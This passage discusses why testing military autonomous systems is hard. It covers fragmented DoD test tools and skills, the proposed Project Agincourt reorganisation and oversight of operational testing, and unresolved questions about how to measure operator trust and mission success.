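DoD says in its guidebook that there are few facilities and tools for testing autonomy, and that individual programmes built most of them for their own use. A programme with its own simulator and test range can easily end up with its own measures too. DoD also says that many experienced testers lack training in autonomy and many autonomy specialists have no experience of military testing.

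A reorganisation may reduce this fragmentation. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a central office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The office could require every programme to report the same measures. But a task force that also has to deploy drones may be reluctant to fail them, so its tests would need independent scrutiny. A Senate bill would give operational test authority to a similar robotics command, though Congress may not adopt it.

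These institutional problems can explain only part of the gap. Testers asked for measures of trust and coverage years before the 2025 cuts, and psychologists outside the Pentagon also disagree about what trust is. Steckler expects that a total war with a peer adversary would reduce most barriers to military AI, but that some technical and industrial problems would remain even with abundant resources. With more staff and money, testers could fly 299 searches instead of 29 and keep better records of each, but they would still have to decide whether a search counts as a success if the operator had to stop a drone from hitting a cliff.
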